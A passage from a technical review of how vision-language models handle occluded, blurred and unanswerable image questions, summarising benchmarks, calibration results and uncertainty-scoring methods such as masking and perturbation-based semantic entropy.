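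Random masking is a necessary control because a dark area can raise a model's entropy for reasons unrelated to the question, since it makes the photograph unusual and always covers something. The control places a mask of the same size, shape and darkness elsewhere in the photograph. If entropy rises by 0.5 nats with the targeted mask and by 0.4 with the random one, only 0.1 nats comes from losing the evidence. The gap was much wider in the comparison of targeted and random masks described earlier.

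### Spatial scenes with a hidden target

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Knowing*, avoid pasted patches altogether. They generate furnished rooms in 3D, pick a target that is the only object of its kind in the room, and place another object on the line of sight between it and the camera. Because they control the renderer, they can measure the occlusion exactly, by rendering the same view with and without the occluder:

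$$r = \frac{\text{target pixels visible with the occluder}}{\text{target pixels visible without it}}.$$

If a chair fills 4,000 pixels in the open view and 180 behind a cabinet, $r$ is 0.045. Zhang and colleagues count anything below 0.05 as full occlusion and the rest as partial. Their 5,928 questions cover whether the target is visible, where it is relative to another object, which of two objects is nearer, and which is larger. When the target is fully hidden, the visibility question can still be answered, but the correct response to the other three is "Cannot determine". For partly hidden targets, they kept only questions that human reviewers could reliably work out from the picture.

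Eight VLMs answered multiple-choice questions that offered "Cannot determine" wherever it applied. The last column below, which is not in the paper, follows from the precision that Zhang and colleagues report for each model's abstentions and the 22% share of unanswerable questions.

| Model | Correct on answerable questions | "Cannot determine" on unanswerable questions | "Cannot determine" on answerable questions (computed) |
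|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51.6% | 42.0% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 52.0% | 45.5% | 13% |
| InternVL3-8B | 62.9% | 8.3% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 43.7% | 63.6% | 25% |
| GPT-5-mini | 66.2% | 8.4% | 1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.0% | 21.1% | 5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 56.8% | 49.4% | 14% |
| Gemini-3.0-Flash | 63.3% | 51.4% | 9% |

Three of the eight models chose "Cannot determine" on fewer than 23.3% of the unanswerable questions, the rate expected from random guessing. GPT-4o was the best at abstaining but had the lowest accuracy on answerable questions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models often abstain more because they become more cautious overall, not because they recognise which evidence is unreliable.

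The computed column supports only part of that conclusion. Every model abstained more often on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones, by a factor of about 2.5 (GPT-4o) to 6 (GPT-5-mini), so abstention is some indication that evidence is missing. GPT-4o's accuracy is also low partly because its abstentions count as errors. When it did answer an answerable question, it was right about 58% of the time, compared with 67% for GPT-5-mini. The trade-off between accuracy and abstention is not fixed, since Gemini-3.0-Flash had high accuracy and still abstained on half the unanswerable questions.

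The models did well on the visibility questions, so a failure to detect occlusion is less likely to explain their low abstention rates. A model can report that a chair is hidden and still pick an answer when asked how far away it is. Models tended to abstain more as less of the target remained visible, but the trend was weak, and some rarely abstained even when less than 5% was visible.

A stricter prompt mostly traded accuracy on answerable questions for more abstention on unanswerable ones. When the prompt instructed GPT-5-mini to check first whether the evidence was sufficient and the viewpoint reliable, its abstention on unanswerable questions rose from 8.4% to 30.4%, but its accuracy on answerable ones fell from 66.2% to 54.7%. Fine-tuning improved results on both types. On a separate set of held-out questions, it raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 53.1% to 74.6% on answerable questions and from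 69.3% to 94.7% on unanswerable ones. However, the training and test rooms came from the same generator, so the model may have learned to recognize inserted cabinets as well as missing evidence.

Gemini-2.5-Flash's tendency to abstain when objects were hidden did not carry over to misleading views. Zhang and colleagues also moved the camera close to one of two similar objects, so that the picture suggested the wrong answer about their real sizes. The model abstained on only 4.8% of these questions, compared with 49.4% of the unanswerable occlusion questions, and usually chose the object that looked larger. Abstaining is not always right here, because a single picture sometimes contains enough geometry to work out the true sizes.

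### An "unknown" option that models rarely choose

Lan and colleagues removed visual evidence from a simpler task. POPE is a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether a named object is in an image. They added "unknown" as a third option for 300 of its questions, half of them about objects that are present, and degraded the images in several ways. One condition blackened 75% of the image area. Another, which they call "blur", mixed the image with 75% random noise, and a third left the image out. The models chose "unknown" at these rates:

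| Model | Intact image | 75% black | 75% noise | No image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3% | 9% | 78% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 1% | 5% | 81% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 0% | 0% | 1% | 11% |
| Molmo-7B | 1% | 2% | 16% | 0% |

An object may still be visible in a mostly black image, so "unknown" is not always the right answer. But Qwen3-VL-8B never answered "unknown" on these images. It answered "no" for 42% of the objects that were present, up from 5% on intact images.

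That "no" is a fair answer about a covered dog if "Is there a dog in the image?" is taken to mean "Can you see a dog?" The same reading makes sense of the last column, where five of the seven models, given no image, answered "no" to every question when they gave a definite answer. Questions about size or depth, like those of Zhang and colleagues, have no such default answer, so they show more clearly when a model gives a definite answer without enough evidence.

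The rate of "unknown" answers also doesn't track how much evidence was removed. Qwen3-VL-32B chose "unknown" for 81% of the noisy images but for none of the questions without an image. The difference between noise and black is partly reasonable, since the model's accuracy on the ordinary yes-or-no version of the task fell to 60% under noise but only to 81% under black. That can't explain why it never chose "unknown" when the image was missing.

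Covering the object in question often did not change the answer. On POPE questions about objects that were present, the models answered "yes" 93–99% of the time with the original image, 67–94% with the object blackened along its outline, and 44–84% with the rectangle around it blackened. Six models were also tested on images in which an editing program had replaced the object with a different one, and they still answered "yes" to 27–63% of the questions about the original object.

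The probabilities shifted more than the answers did. Lan and colleagues measured the margin

$$\Delta = \log p(\text{yes}) - \log p(\text{no}).$$

The margin averaged 4.56 on intact images, or odds of about 96 to 1 for "yes". Blackening the outline reduced it to 2.20 (9 to 1), and blackening the rectangle reduced it to 1.14 (3 to 1). The outline mask lowered the margin for 86% of the questions, even though the answer usually stayed "yes". A confidence signal based on token probabilities can therefore reflect an occlusion even when the final answer does not change.

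Accuracy also depends on how the experimenter removes the evidence. When Lan and colleagues deleted a random 75% of the visual tokens, accuracy on POPE fell by only about 3 percentage points for LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-4B. When they blackened 75% of the image before it reached the encoder, accuracy fell by 18 points for each model. The encoder passes information between patches before it outputs the visual tokens, so the remaining tokens can contain information about the deleted ones. Randomly scattered deletions also tend to leave part of most objects.

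### Why confidence outlasts the evidence

When part of an image is covered, a model can still use two kinds of regularity to answer. One is the language prior, an expectation learned from text. If "5 ml" often follows "the dose is" in the training data, the model can give it a high probability whatever the label shows. The other is completion from context, in which the model infers the hidden part of the picture from the visible part. A stove, a sink and a worktop make a refrigerator likely even if a black rectangle covers it.

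Images that contradict common knowledge expose the language prior most directly. *VAUQ* (Park, Oh and colleagues, 2026) used ViLP, a dataset that pairs each question with one image that fits common knowledge and another that contradicts it. On the contradictory images, token entropy became 40.9% worse at identifying the errors of LLaVA-1.5-7B. The model could be fluent, confident and wrong because it could produce the expected answer without using the image. *HARMONY* (2025), which develops another uncertainty estimate for VLMs, also lists the tendency to overlook image evidence as an obstacle to estimating uncertainty.

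Masking offers a way to detect this kind of confidence. If an answer rests on the image, covering the relevant part should make the model less certain; if it rests on a prior, little should change. *Detecting Unreliable Responses in Generative Vision-Language Models via Visual Uncertainty* starts from the same hypothesis and compares the output probabilities before and after removing the relevant evidence. Park and colleagues remove the visual tokens that received the most attention while the model generated its answer, and compute

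$$u = H_{\text{full}} - \alpha\,(H_{\text{masked}} - H_{\text{full}}),$$

where $H$ is the mean token entropy of the answer and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second term. Suppose the answer "10 ml" has an entropy of 0.34 nats. If masking raises it to 1.20, then with $\alpha = 1$ the score is 0.34 − 0.86 = −0.52. If masking raises it only to 0.40, the score is 0.34 − 0.06 = 0.28, which marks the answer as more doubtful although the original entropy was the same.

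In tests by Park and colleagues on ViLP, this score separated LLaVA-1.5-7B's right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.64 for semantic entropy. Wang and colleagues instead used the score to distinguish low-quality VizWiz images from clean ones. With Gemma 4 12B, the AUROC was 0.79 for entropy without a mask, 0.85 with a random mask and 0.87 with the attention mask, so random masking produced most of the gain. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the three values were 0.78, 0.75 and 0.80. Such AUROCs are uncertain by about ±0.04 to 0.07, so neither result establishes that using attention to choose what to mask matters much for this task.

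The score also penalises answers that are right for reasons other than the picture. A model asked how many minutes are in the hour shown on a clock should answer "60" just as confidently when the clock is covered. Guesses from context can also be reasonable. If the thumb hides only the "l" in "10 ml", hardly any other unit fits. But if it hides the "10", the most common dose is still a guess, and acting on it could hurt someone.

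A guess is reasonable when its confidence matches how often the context is right. If four out of five kitchens that look like this one have a refrigerator in the covered spot, a well-calibrated model would answer "yes" with 80% confidence, not 99%. The high rate of "yes" after Lan and colleagues blackened an object doesn't show whether the answers were well calibrated or overconfident, because every object in that test had really been there. The swapped objects are a harder test of the same reliance on context, since the context still suggests "yes" but the picture shows something else.

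### Is the answer format to blame?

Both studies offered "Cannot determine" or "unknown" as an option, so the tests did not strictly force the models to give a definite answer. But listing several definite answers and only one refusal may still push a model towards answering, which could make it look more confident than it is.

Zhang and colleagues checked this by asking Gemini-2.5-Flash 600 of their questions without answer options. Removing the options made no visible difference on the occlusion questions. The rate of correct abstention was 56.7% without options and 56.0% with them, and accuracy on answerable questions was 49.3% without and 49.1% with. However, the model still had to reply with a single word such as "left", "right" or "unsure", and it was already one of the more cautious of the eight models. The check therefore doesn't show whether GPT-5-mini, whose rate of correct abstention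 was 8.4%, would abstain more in free text.

The same check included a version with no image. In that version, Gemini-2.5-Flash abstained on 49.3% of the unanswerable occlusion questions, hardly less than when it was given an image of the room with the target hidden. It gave definite answers to about half of these questions without a picture, which suggests that those answers came from the wording of the question and the language prior.

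Lan and colleagues tried two open formats. In the first, they asked for the most likely objects in an image and recorded the target name's rank among all possible first tokens. Its median rank was 85 with the original image and 458 after the object was swapped. They take the low starting rank as a sign that models represent the object only weakly, but this is weak evidence because a list can begin with an article, a number or another object. The drop does show that the swap affected the output.

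Their second check used AMBER, a benchmark in which models describe images freely. With 75% of the image blackened, the share of annotated content that Qwen3-VL-8B mentioned fell from 47.6% to 36.9%, while the share of mentioned objects that were not in the image rose from 6.8% to 9.8%. The model mostly described less and invented only slightly more. The other models also described less, and each had a somewhat higher share of invented objects.

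Without an image, Qwen3-VL-8B invented objects in 95.5% of its descriptions and Gemma-3-12B in 99.9%, but Qwen3-VL-32B did so in only 5.1%. InternVL3-8B and Molmo-7B scored zero on both invented objects and coverage, which would fit replies that named no objects, although Lan and colleagues warn that such extreme scores may partly reflect how the benchmark evaluates text. Qwen3-VL-32B had answered "no" to every POPE question without an image, even though "unknown" was an option. For this model at least, being given a choice of answers seems to have led to definite answers that it mostly avoids when describing freely.

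## Blur: when the whole picture is degraded

Where occlusion removes evidence in one place, blur weakens fine detail across the whole picture, by an amount that can be calculated.

### What blur removes

Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. The weights follow a bell curve,

$$G(x, y) = \frac{1}{2\pi\sigma^2}\, e^{-(x^2 + y^2)/(2\sigma^2)},$$

where $x$ and $y$ are distances from the pixel and $\sigma$, also in pixels, sets the strength of the blur.

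A pattern of light and dark stripes shows what the averaging destroys. The spatial frequency $f$ of the stripes is the number of repeats per pixel, so stripes with a period of 4 pixels have $f = 1/4$. Blur pulls light and dark towards the same grey, and it multiplies the contrast between them by

$$e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2 f^2}.$$

With $\sigma = 2$ and a period of 4 pixels, the exponent is about −4.93, which leaves 0.7% of the contrast. Wider stripes keep much more:

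| Period of the pattern | Contrast left at σ = 2 | Contrast left at σ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 pixels | 0.7% | almost 0% |
| 8 pixels | 29% | 0.7% |
| 16 pixels | 73% | 29% |
| 32 pixels | 93% | 73% |

Suppose again that the label's ink has a brightness of 30 and its paper 200. In small print with a period of 4 pixels, a blur of $\sigma = 2$ shrinks the difference of 170 to about 1, and since image files usually store brightness in whole steps, hardly anything is left to read. The strokes of the "10", which is about 20 pixels high, might repeat every 8 pixels. They keep a difference of about 50 at $\sigma = 2$, which is readable, but only about 1 at $\sigma = 4$. The outline of the bottle stays visible at both levels of blur. So the strength of a blur, like that of an occlusion, has to be judged against the evidence the question needs, though for blur the size of that evidence matters rather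 than its position.

Gaussian blur is a convenient approximation of the blur cameras produce. An out-of-focus lens spreads each point over a disc, and a moving camera smears it along a line, which can erase the vertical strokes of a letter and leave the horizontal ones. Other degradations also affect the whole picture. Noise adds random values that hide faint detail, darkness limits the image to a few brightness levels, and JPEG compression discards fine detail block by block.

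Accuracy tends to decline slightly under moderate blur and sharply under heavy blur. *The Illusion of Grounding* (2026) reports this pattern for four VLMs. When the prompt also contained distracting documents, every model lost more accuracy than the sum of its losses from blur alone and from the documents alone.

Models generally predict that blur will lower their accuracy. In *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, Kim and Moon (2026) showed models three example questions with images at one level of degradation and asked how many of 100 such questions they would answer correctly. Of 25 open models, 24 predicted a drop from blur, and 23 predicted too large a drop. Many expected to get nothing right, although guessing on multiple-choice questions would get some right. GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 made much better predictions, but did no better than a forecast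 based on how much other models' accuracy fell.

### Stated confidence on degraded images

An early test found that models mostly don't state lower confidence when given a blurred photograph, even if they predict trouble with such images. In *Know What You do Not Know*, Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025) gave GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus, all long since superseded, 36 everyday questions and 29 deliberately tricky ones about scenes in Japan. They degraded the images with defocus blur, noise or JPEG compression at five severities, asked for a confidence between 0 and 100%, and checked the answers by hand.

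On the everyday questions, accuracy fell slightly as severity rose, while stated confidence stayed fairly stable and, on average, above accuracy throughout. On the tricky questions, the gap between confidence and accuracy clearly widened. Borszukovszki and colleagues fitted a straight line to the calibration error (ECE) against severity. For defocus blur on the tricky questions, severity accounted for 95% of the variation in Claude's ECE, 70% in Gemini's and 68% in GPT-4V's. On the everyday questions, the shares were 54%, 11% and 28%. These shares measure how closely a handful of points follow the line, not how much ECE changed with severity.

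In one example, Claude's confidence fell too slowly as blur increased. Asked where a photograph was taken, Claude correctly named the Togetsukyo Bridge in Kyoto with 90% confidence. With more blur, its answer became "Kyoto, Japan", and its confidence fell in steps to 70%. At the fourth severity level, it incorrectly named Lake Como in Italy with 75% confidence. At the fifth, it answered "Lake" with 60% confidence.

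GPT-4V had the lowest ECE on both sets of questions and refused to answer blurred images more often than the other two models. Refusing is sensible when nothing is readable, but the ECE leaves out refused questions, so a model that refuses the worst images is scored only on easier ones. GPT-4V's lower ECE is therefore only partial evidence that its confidence figures are better. The models were more likely to recognise heavy blur than heavy noise, which they sometimes mistook for a pointillist painting.

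These three models did not expose their token probabilities, so the study could not check whether the probabilities reflected the damage. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, checked this with two open models of about 2 billion parameters, Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM. Ferdous degraded 100 photographs of dishes in six ways at three severities, and the models had to pick each dish's name from four options. Qwen2-VL-2B stated an average confidence between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition. SmolVLM rarely gave a usable number.

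| Condition (Qwen2-VL-2B) | Accuracy | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, mean token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Strongest motion blur | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Shrunk to 15% and enlarged again | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Darkest, with noise | 0.22 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

Token probability looks far better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but the AUROCs are based on very few errors. The model made only one error on the 100 clean photographs, so the AUROC of 0.92 means only that it gave about 91 of its 99 right answers a higher probability than its one wrong answer. It made seven and eight errors in the two blurred conditions. Blur reduced accuracy only slightly because the task needs little fine detail. Colour and coarse shape are often enough to tell a pizza from three randomly chosen dishes.

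Both signals failed in the darkest condition, where accuracy fell by 77 percentage points but stated confidence fell by only 3 points and token probability by 6. Rescaling didn't help. Ferdous fitted a temperature of 0.5 on clean images, which squares the odds and turns a confidence of 0.90 into about 0.99. This cut the ECE on clean images from 0.090 to 0.002 but raised it in the dark from 0.650 to 0.756.

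The model's accuracy in the dark is unclear. *Bigger or Cheaper?* (Ferdous, 2026), a follow-up dated one day later, reports an accuracy of 0.60 for the same model at the same precision and darkness setting. The follow-up deliberately accepts bare replies that ignore the requested format, which may explain part of the difference. It also tests Qwen2-VL-7B. With both sizes compressed to 4 bits per parameter, going from 2 to 7 billion parameters raised the average AUROC of token probability from 0.80 to 0.98, but that of stated confidence only from 0.61 to 0.69.

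The larger model's token probability also fell when it should. Ferdous set a threshold at which the 7B model would answer 90% of the clean photographs. With the same threshold in the darkest condition, it answered 39% and made no errors. This is encouraging, but 39 answers are too few to rule out a true error rate of several percent.

Kim and Moon found a similar pattern in more models. The average probability that each model gave to its own answers tracked its loss of accuracy at lower resolution, while the confidence it stated after each answer contained little of this information. But token probabilities do not always track accuracy, as the results for small models in the dark show. *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs* (2026) also found that mean confidence hardly changed while accuracy dropped sharply as noise covered the key evidence. In *MedQ-Deg* (2026), a benchmark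 of degraded medical images, the gap between confidence and performance grew with the severity of degradation for every model. *Uncertainty as Perceptual Testimony in Vision-Language Models* reports a small test of Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 30 images, in which the model named specific visual reasons for its answers but kept its stated confidence near the maximum under mild degradation.

### When telling a model to abstain helps

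Telling the model that it may decline to answer is a simpler remedy than improving its confidence score. Wang and Nalisnick (2025), in *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?*, tested this with six VLMs, including GPT-4o-mini and several Qwen models. The models sorted 1,000 photographs into ten everyday categories, such as cat, ship and truck, at increasing levels of noise, blur or pixelation. Wang and Nalisnick compared a prompt that only requested a category with one that also told the model to return "unknown" if it found an image very ambiguous and could not classify it confidently.

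Without that sentence, accuracy dropped as the damage increased. With it, the models rejected more images at each higher severity, and their accuracy on the images they did classify was nearly perfect, including for defocus blur. This result is much better than the one Lan and colleagues got by adding "unknown" to a yes-or-no question. One difference is that Wang and Nalisnick told the models when to use the option and let them reason first. The reasoning mattered for Llama 3.2 and Qwen2, the oldest models in the test. They seldom rejected an image when they had to reply with the label alone, but did so far more often when the prompt told them to describe the image first.

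The same instruction, which allowed models to answer "unknown", helped only marginally on pictures of galaxies. Wang and Nalisnick took 5,000 images from Galaxy Zoo, a project in which volunteers classify galaxies by shape, and sorted them by how much the volunteers disagreed. The models' accuracy dropped as disagreement rose. Wang and Nalisnick suspect that the models lack the knowledge needed to recognise a doubtful galaxy. The kind of doubt may matter too. Anyone can see that a picture of a cat is blurred, but someone who doesn't know where the border between "round" and "cigar-shaped" lies may not notice that a galaxy is halfway between them.

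To predict which case applies, they asked a model for 20 captions of the same image, turned each caption into a vector $e_i$, and computed the diversity

$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i, e_j), \qquad n = 20.$$

If all captions are the same, $D$ is 0. On the damaged photographs, $D$ rose with severity and was higher for the images that the models rejected. On the galaxies, it stayed flat however much the volunteers disagreed. The captions can therefore be used, without labelled answers, as a partial warning that an instruction to abstain won't work.

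An instruction to abstain can also make a model reject images it should classify. In another test, the models had to classify heart recordings (ECGs) as normal or abnormal and reject plots of random lines. GPT-4o-mini rejected all 500 random plots, but it also rejected about 890 of the 1,000 real ECGs, so only 36% of its rejections were correct.

### Blur as a way to measure doubt

In these experiments, blur causes uncertainty, and the test is whether an uncertainty score is higher for the blurred photograph than for the sharp one. Some methods instead use blur to measure uncertainty. They make slightly altered copies of the user's photograph, which may itself be sharp, and check whether the model's answer stays the same.

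Zhang, Zhang and Zheng (2024), in *VL-Uncertainty*, compare this to a near-sighted person who recognises an object with or without glasses and can therefore be sure of it. Their method works as follows:

1. The model answers the original question at a low temperature. This is the answer to judge.
2. A program blurs the image with radii of 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4, and a small language model rephrases the question five times, with increasing freedom.
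3. The program pairs the mildest blur with the mildest rephrasing, and so on up to the strongest. The VLM answers each of the five pairs at a higher temperature.
4. A language model groups the five answers by meaning, and the score $U$ is the semantic entropy of the groups.
5. If $U$ is above 1, the method flags the original answer as wrong.

With natural logarithms, five answers that split three, one and one give an entropy of 0.95, and a split of two, two and one gives 1.05. The threshold therefore flags an answer exactly when fewer than three of the five answers share a meaning. The score doesn't depend on whether the majority agrees with the original answer. If the model first answered "10 ml" and then "15 ml" five times, $U$ would be 0.

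Zhang and colleagues tested ten VLMs on four benchmarks and counted how often the method correctly labelled an answer as right or wrong. It did better than plain semantic entropy in all 40 combinations of model and benchmark. For LLaVA-1.5-7B on the 218 questions of MM-Vet, it was correct 82.1% of the time, compared with 72.5% for semantic entropy. Blurring alone gave 77.1% and rephrasing alone 74.3%.

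Those figures depend heavily on the settings. Stopping at a radius of 1.0 instead of 1.4 lowered the 82.1% to 74.3%, and rephrasing the questions with a 7-billion-parameter model instead of a 3-billion-parameter one lowered it to 73.4%. It is unclear why a more capable rephraser would lower the result so much. Every default setting was the best one on these same 218 questions, so part of the advantage probably comes from fitting the settings to the test.

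### A fixed question and small changes to the image

Huy, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Semantic Entropy*, object that rephrasing the question mixes two kinds of doubt. If the answers change because the wording changed, the score measures sensitivity to the prompt and says little about the image. To find out which change matters more, they combined several rephrasings with several altered images, collected an answer for every combination and grouped the answers by meaning. For a group $c$ of $n_c$ answers, of which $n_c(l)$ come from rephrasing $l$ and $n_c(m)$ from image version $m$, they computed

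$$P_T(c) = \frac{\max_l n_c(l)}{n_c}, \qquad P_I(c) = \frac{\max_m n_c(m)}{n_c}.$$

If six of eight answers in a group come from the same rephrasing, $P_T$ is 0.75. If the eight answers come evenly from four image versions, $P_I$ is 0.25, and the wording explains the group better than the image does. On ViLP, the dataset with pictures that contradict common knowledge, Qwen2.5-VL had an average $P_T$ of 54% and an average $P_I$ of 39%. $P_T$ was higher than $P_I$ in all four models, though for Gemma 3 the difference was only 37% to 35%.

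Their second objection is that VL-Uncertainty blurs the picture by increasing amounts but gives every answer the same weight. A heavily blurred copy is in effect a different picture, so a changed answer there is weak evidence about the original.

Visual Semantic Entropy therefore leaves the question alone and changes the image by a small, fixed amount. By default that change is noise rather than blur, with a standard deviation of 20 brightness levels. The VLM answers ten noisy copies, and the method groups the answers and picks from each group the answer $p_k$ that is closest in meaning to the others. With $w_k$ as the group's share of the answers and $d$ as a distance in meaning, the score is

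$$u = \sum_{k \neq k'} w_k\, w_{k'}\, d(p_k, p_{k'}).$$

Suppose the answers about the bottle fall into groups of six, three and one, and any two doses are 0.9 apart. The products of the groups' shares, summed over all ordered pairs of different groups, total 0.54. Multiplying by the distance gives a $u$ of about 0.49. If the answers were split the same way among "pouch", "bag" and "pocket", with distances of 0.3, $u$ would be only 0.16. Semantic entropy would be 0.90 in both cases.

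On A-OKVQA, a set of questions that need common sense as well as the picture, the scores separated right and wrong answers with these AUROCs:

| Model | Semantic entropy | VL-Uncertainty | Semantic entropy with noisy copies | Visual Semantic Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.702 | 0.756 | 0.761 | 0.783 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.732 | 0.715 | 0.775 | 0.778 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.746 | 0.706 | 0.788 | 0.798 |

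Most of the gain over semantic entropy comes from the noisy copies, and the distances between groups add little. VL-Uncertainty did worse than plain semantic entropy for two of these three models, a less favourable result than in its own paper.

Changing the image can reveal errors that a model repeats in every sample. Huy and colleagues looked at wrong answers on ViLP for which Qwen2.5-VL's internal representation of the image appeared confident. Adding noise to the images raised the entropy of the sampled answers by 0.16 on average.

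It is less certain whether the score measures doubt about the relevant evidence. Huy and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.791 when they added noise only to the objects named in the question or answer, and 0.752 when they added it only to the rest of the image. They take this as a sign that the score reflects the meaning of the image. But the same grouping method scored 0.711 for Qwen2.5-VL without any noise, so noise outside those objects still produced about half the gain of noise on them. The pictures in ViLP don't test poor image quality either, since they are hard because they are unexpected.

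When Huy and colleagues replaced noise with blur, it worked about as well, with an AUROC of 0.749 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.782 for Gemma 3. The blur's radius was 1% of the image size, or about 6 pixels on a photograph 640 pixels wide. They call this small, but it is more than four times the strongest blur in VL-Uncertainty.

### Blurring a photograph that is already blurred

The two uses of blur collide when the user's photograph is out of focus to begin with. A Gaussian blur of width $r$ on top of one of width $\sigma_0$ has the same effect as a single blur of width

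$$\sigma_{\text{total}} = \sqrt{\sigma_0^2 + r^2}.$$

If we treat the blur radii in VL-Uncertainty as standard deviations, its five copies of a sharp photograph have blurs from 0.6 to 1.4. If the photograph already has a blur of 3, the copies' blurs range only from 3.06 to 3.31, so the copies look almost the same.

For the strokes of the "10", which repeat every 8 pixels, the difference between ink and paper in a sharp photograph falls from 170 to 152 in the mildest copy and 93 in the strongest. In the blurred photograph, the difference is only about 11 before the method starts, and it falls to between 9 and 6 in the copies. If the model can't read the dose in the original, it can't read it in any of the copies either, so agreement among its answers isn't evidence that they are right.

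The score should therefore rise and then fall as the original gets blurrier. On a sharp label, the model reads "10 ml" in every copy and the entropy is low. Near the limit of legibility, a little extra blur can change the reading from "10" to "15" or "18", and the entropy rises as it should. Beyond that limit, the result depends on how the model guesses. If it guesses "5 ml" each time, the entropy is zero and the worst photograph looks like the safest. If its guesses vary, the entropy is high, but sampling from the unaltered photograph would also have shown this. This is a prediction from the arithmetic, and experiments could test it by sorting photographs by their initial blur.

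Noisy copies don't converge in the same way, because noise of 20 levels per pixel is large compared with a remaining difference of 11. But noise can't restore digits that are already lost, and a model that always guesses the same dose may keep guessing it.

For very dark photographs, Ferdous recommends checking image quality before the photograph reaches the model, and the same check would help with blur. Software can estimate sharpness from the amount of fine contrast in a photograph, but it would have to measure the label itself, because a sharp picture of a plain white wall also has little fine contrast.

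## Unanswerable and ambiguous questions

Even a sharp photograph of the whole label doesn't contain the answer to every question about the medicine. If the user asks whether they can take it with their other tablets, a better picture won't help, because the answer depends on something the photograph doesn't show. In such cases the uncertainty comes from the question or from how well it matches the image, and "I don't know" is only one of several reasonable responses.

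### Six problems and the response each one needs

Suppose the label clearly reads "Take 10 ml three times a day".

| Problem | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| False premise | "What does the red warning say?", when there is no red warning | Correct the premise |
| Property no image can show | "How warm is the liquid?" | Abstain |
| Missing outside information | "Can I take this with my other tablets?" | Ask which tablets |
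| Mismatched image | "What is the dose?", with a photograph of a dog | Point out the mismatch and ask for the right photograph |
| Ambiguous referent | "What is the dose?", with two different bottles in view | Ask which bottle, or give both doses |
| No right option | "What is the dose? (A) 5 ml (B) 15 ml (C) 20 ml" | Reject the list and give 10 ml |

A question that one photograph can't answer may be answerable from another, so answerability has to be checked for each picture. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes LVLMs Hallucinate Less?*, wrote 100 questions meant to have no certain answer. Some ask for the name of a car's owner, the city where a photograph was taken, or whether two people are sisters. But a picture sometimes shows enough to identify the city, as when Claude 3 Opus recognised a bridge in Kyoto in the blur experiment.

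In the multiple-choice example, the photograph shows the answer, but the list of options doesn't include it. A model that replies "10 ml, which isn't on the list" does better than one that replies "I don't know".

Benchmarks often ignore these differences. Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, count abstention as the right response even when several answers are equally defensible. Chandu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certainly Uncertain*, treat a follow-up question as a way of expressing "I don't know". These scores measure whether a model held back from answering, but not whether it chose the response most helpful to the user.

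### How researchers build them

A language model can rewrite an answerable question so that it can no longer be answered from the image. Madhusudhan and colleagues accept a rewrite only if it is at most 20% longer than the original, differs enough from it in meaning and passes a grammar check. Two VLMs then judge whether the new question is answerable. If both find it answerable, the program tries again up to five times. If they disagree, a person decides. Human annotators confirmed 98% of a sample of the questions accepted as unanswerable.

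This filter tends to keep questions that VLMs can classify as unanswerable, and the two judges come from the same model family as the models under test. Madhusudhan and colleagues acknowledge this overlap, which could make the abstention rates they report too high.

Chandu and colleagues use both rewriting and image editing to build CertainlyUncertain, a dataset of about 178,000 questions. For part of it, GPT-4 reads a detailed caption and writes one answerable and one unanswerable question about the same picture. Because GPT-4 works from the caption, it may label a question unanswerable when the answer is visible in the picture but missing from the caption.

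For the rest, they remove an object by inpainting, which fills a hole in an image with plausible background:

1. A program identifies the object that the question is about.
2. A segmentation model outlines the object and masks it.
3. An inpainting model fills the masked area, so that a table with a medicine bottle becomes an empty table.
4. GPT-4V compares the two pictures and writes a question that only the original can answer. The prompt tells it to avoid yes-or-no questions, since "Is there a bottle on the table?" still has a correct answer when the bottle is gone.

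The edited pictures look more natural than the black patches in UNK-VQA, but each step can fail. One author checked about 6,000 inpainted test items and removed some 1,200, or one in five, because the label was wrong. The training items had no such check. Inpainting may also leave traces. Chandu and colleagues tried inpainting irrelevant objects while leaving the question answerable, saw little change in performance, and left these controls out of the dataset. The correct answer for every inpainted picture in it is therefore "I don't know", which could give a model the same kind of shortcut as the blank cells in TUBench.

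Swapping the image is simpler. Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024), who introduced MM-UPD in *Unsolvable Problem Detection*, first discard questions that suit almost any picture. They then shuffle the remaining questions among the images and check the results by hand, which leaves 356 mismatched pairs.

MM-UPD also includes 820 multiple-choice questions with the right option deleted, all of which originally had more than two options. Another 919 questions are paired with the options from a different question, so "What is the dose?" might come with "a dog", "a cat" and "a horse". A model can spot that mismatch without looking at the image, which probably helps explain why He and Chen could predict MM-UPD's labels so well from the text.

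Miyai and colleagues measure dual accuracy, which gives credit only when a model answers the original question correctly and handles its unsolvable version. In their first tests, on models now long superseded, LLaVA-1.5-13B answered 74.4% of the ordinary questions correctly, but its dual accuracy was 0.6% when the right option was missing. GPT-4V scored 80.0% and 49.0%. Adding "None of the above" to the options did not help every model. It raised LLaVA-1.5's dual accuracy to 38.8% but lowered that of the newer LLaVA-NeXT-34B from 53.2% to 29.9%.

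### Scoring accuracy and confidence together

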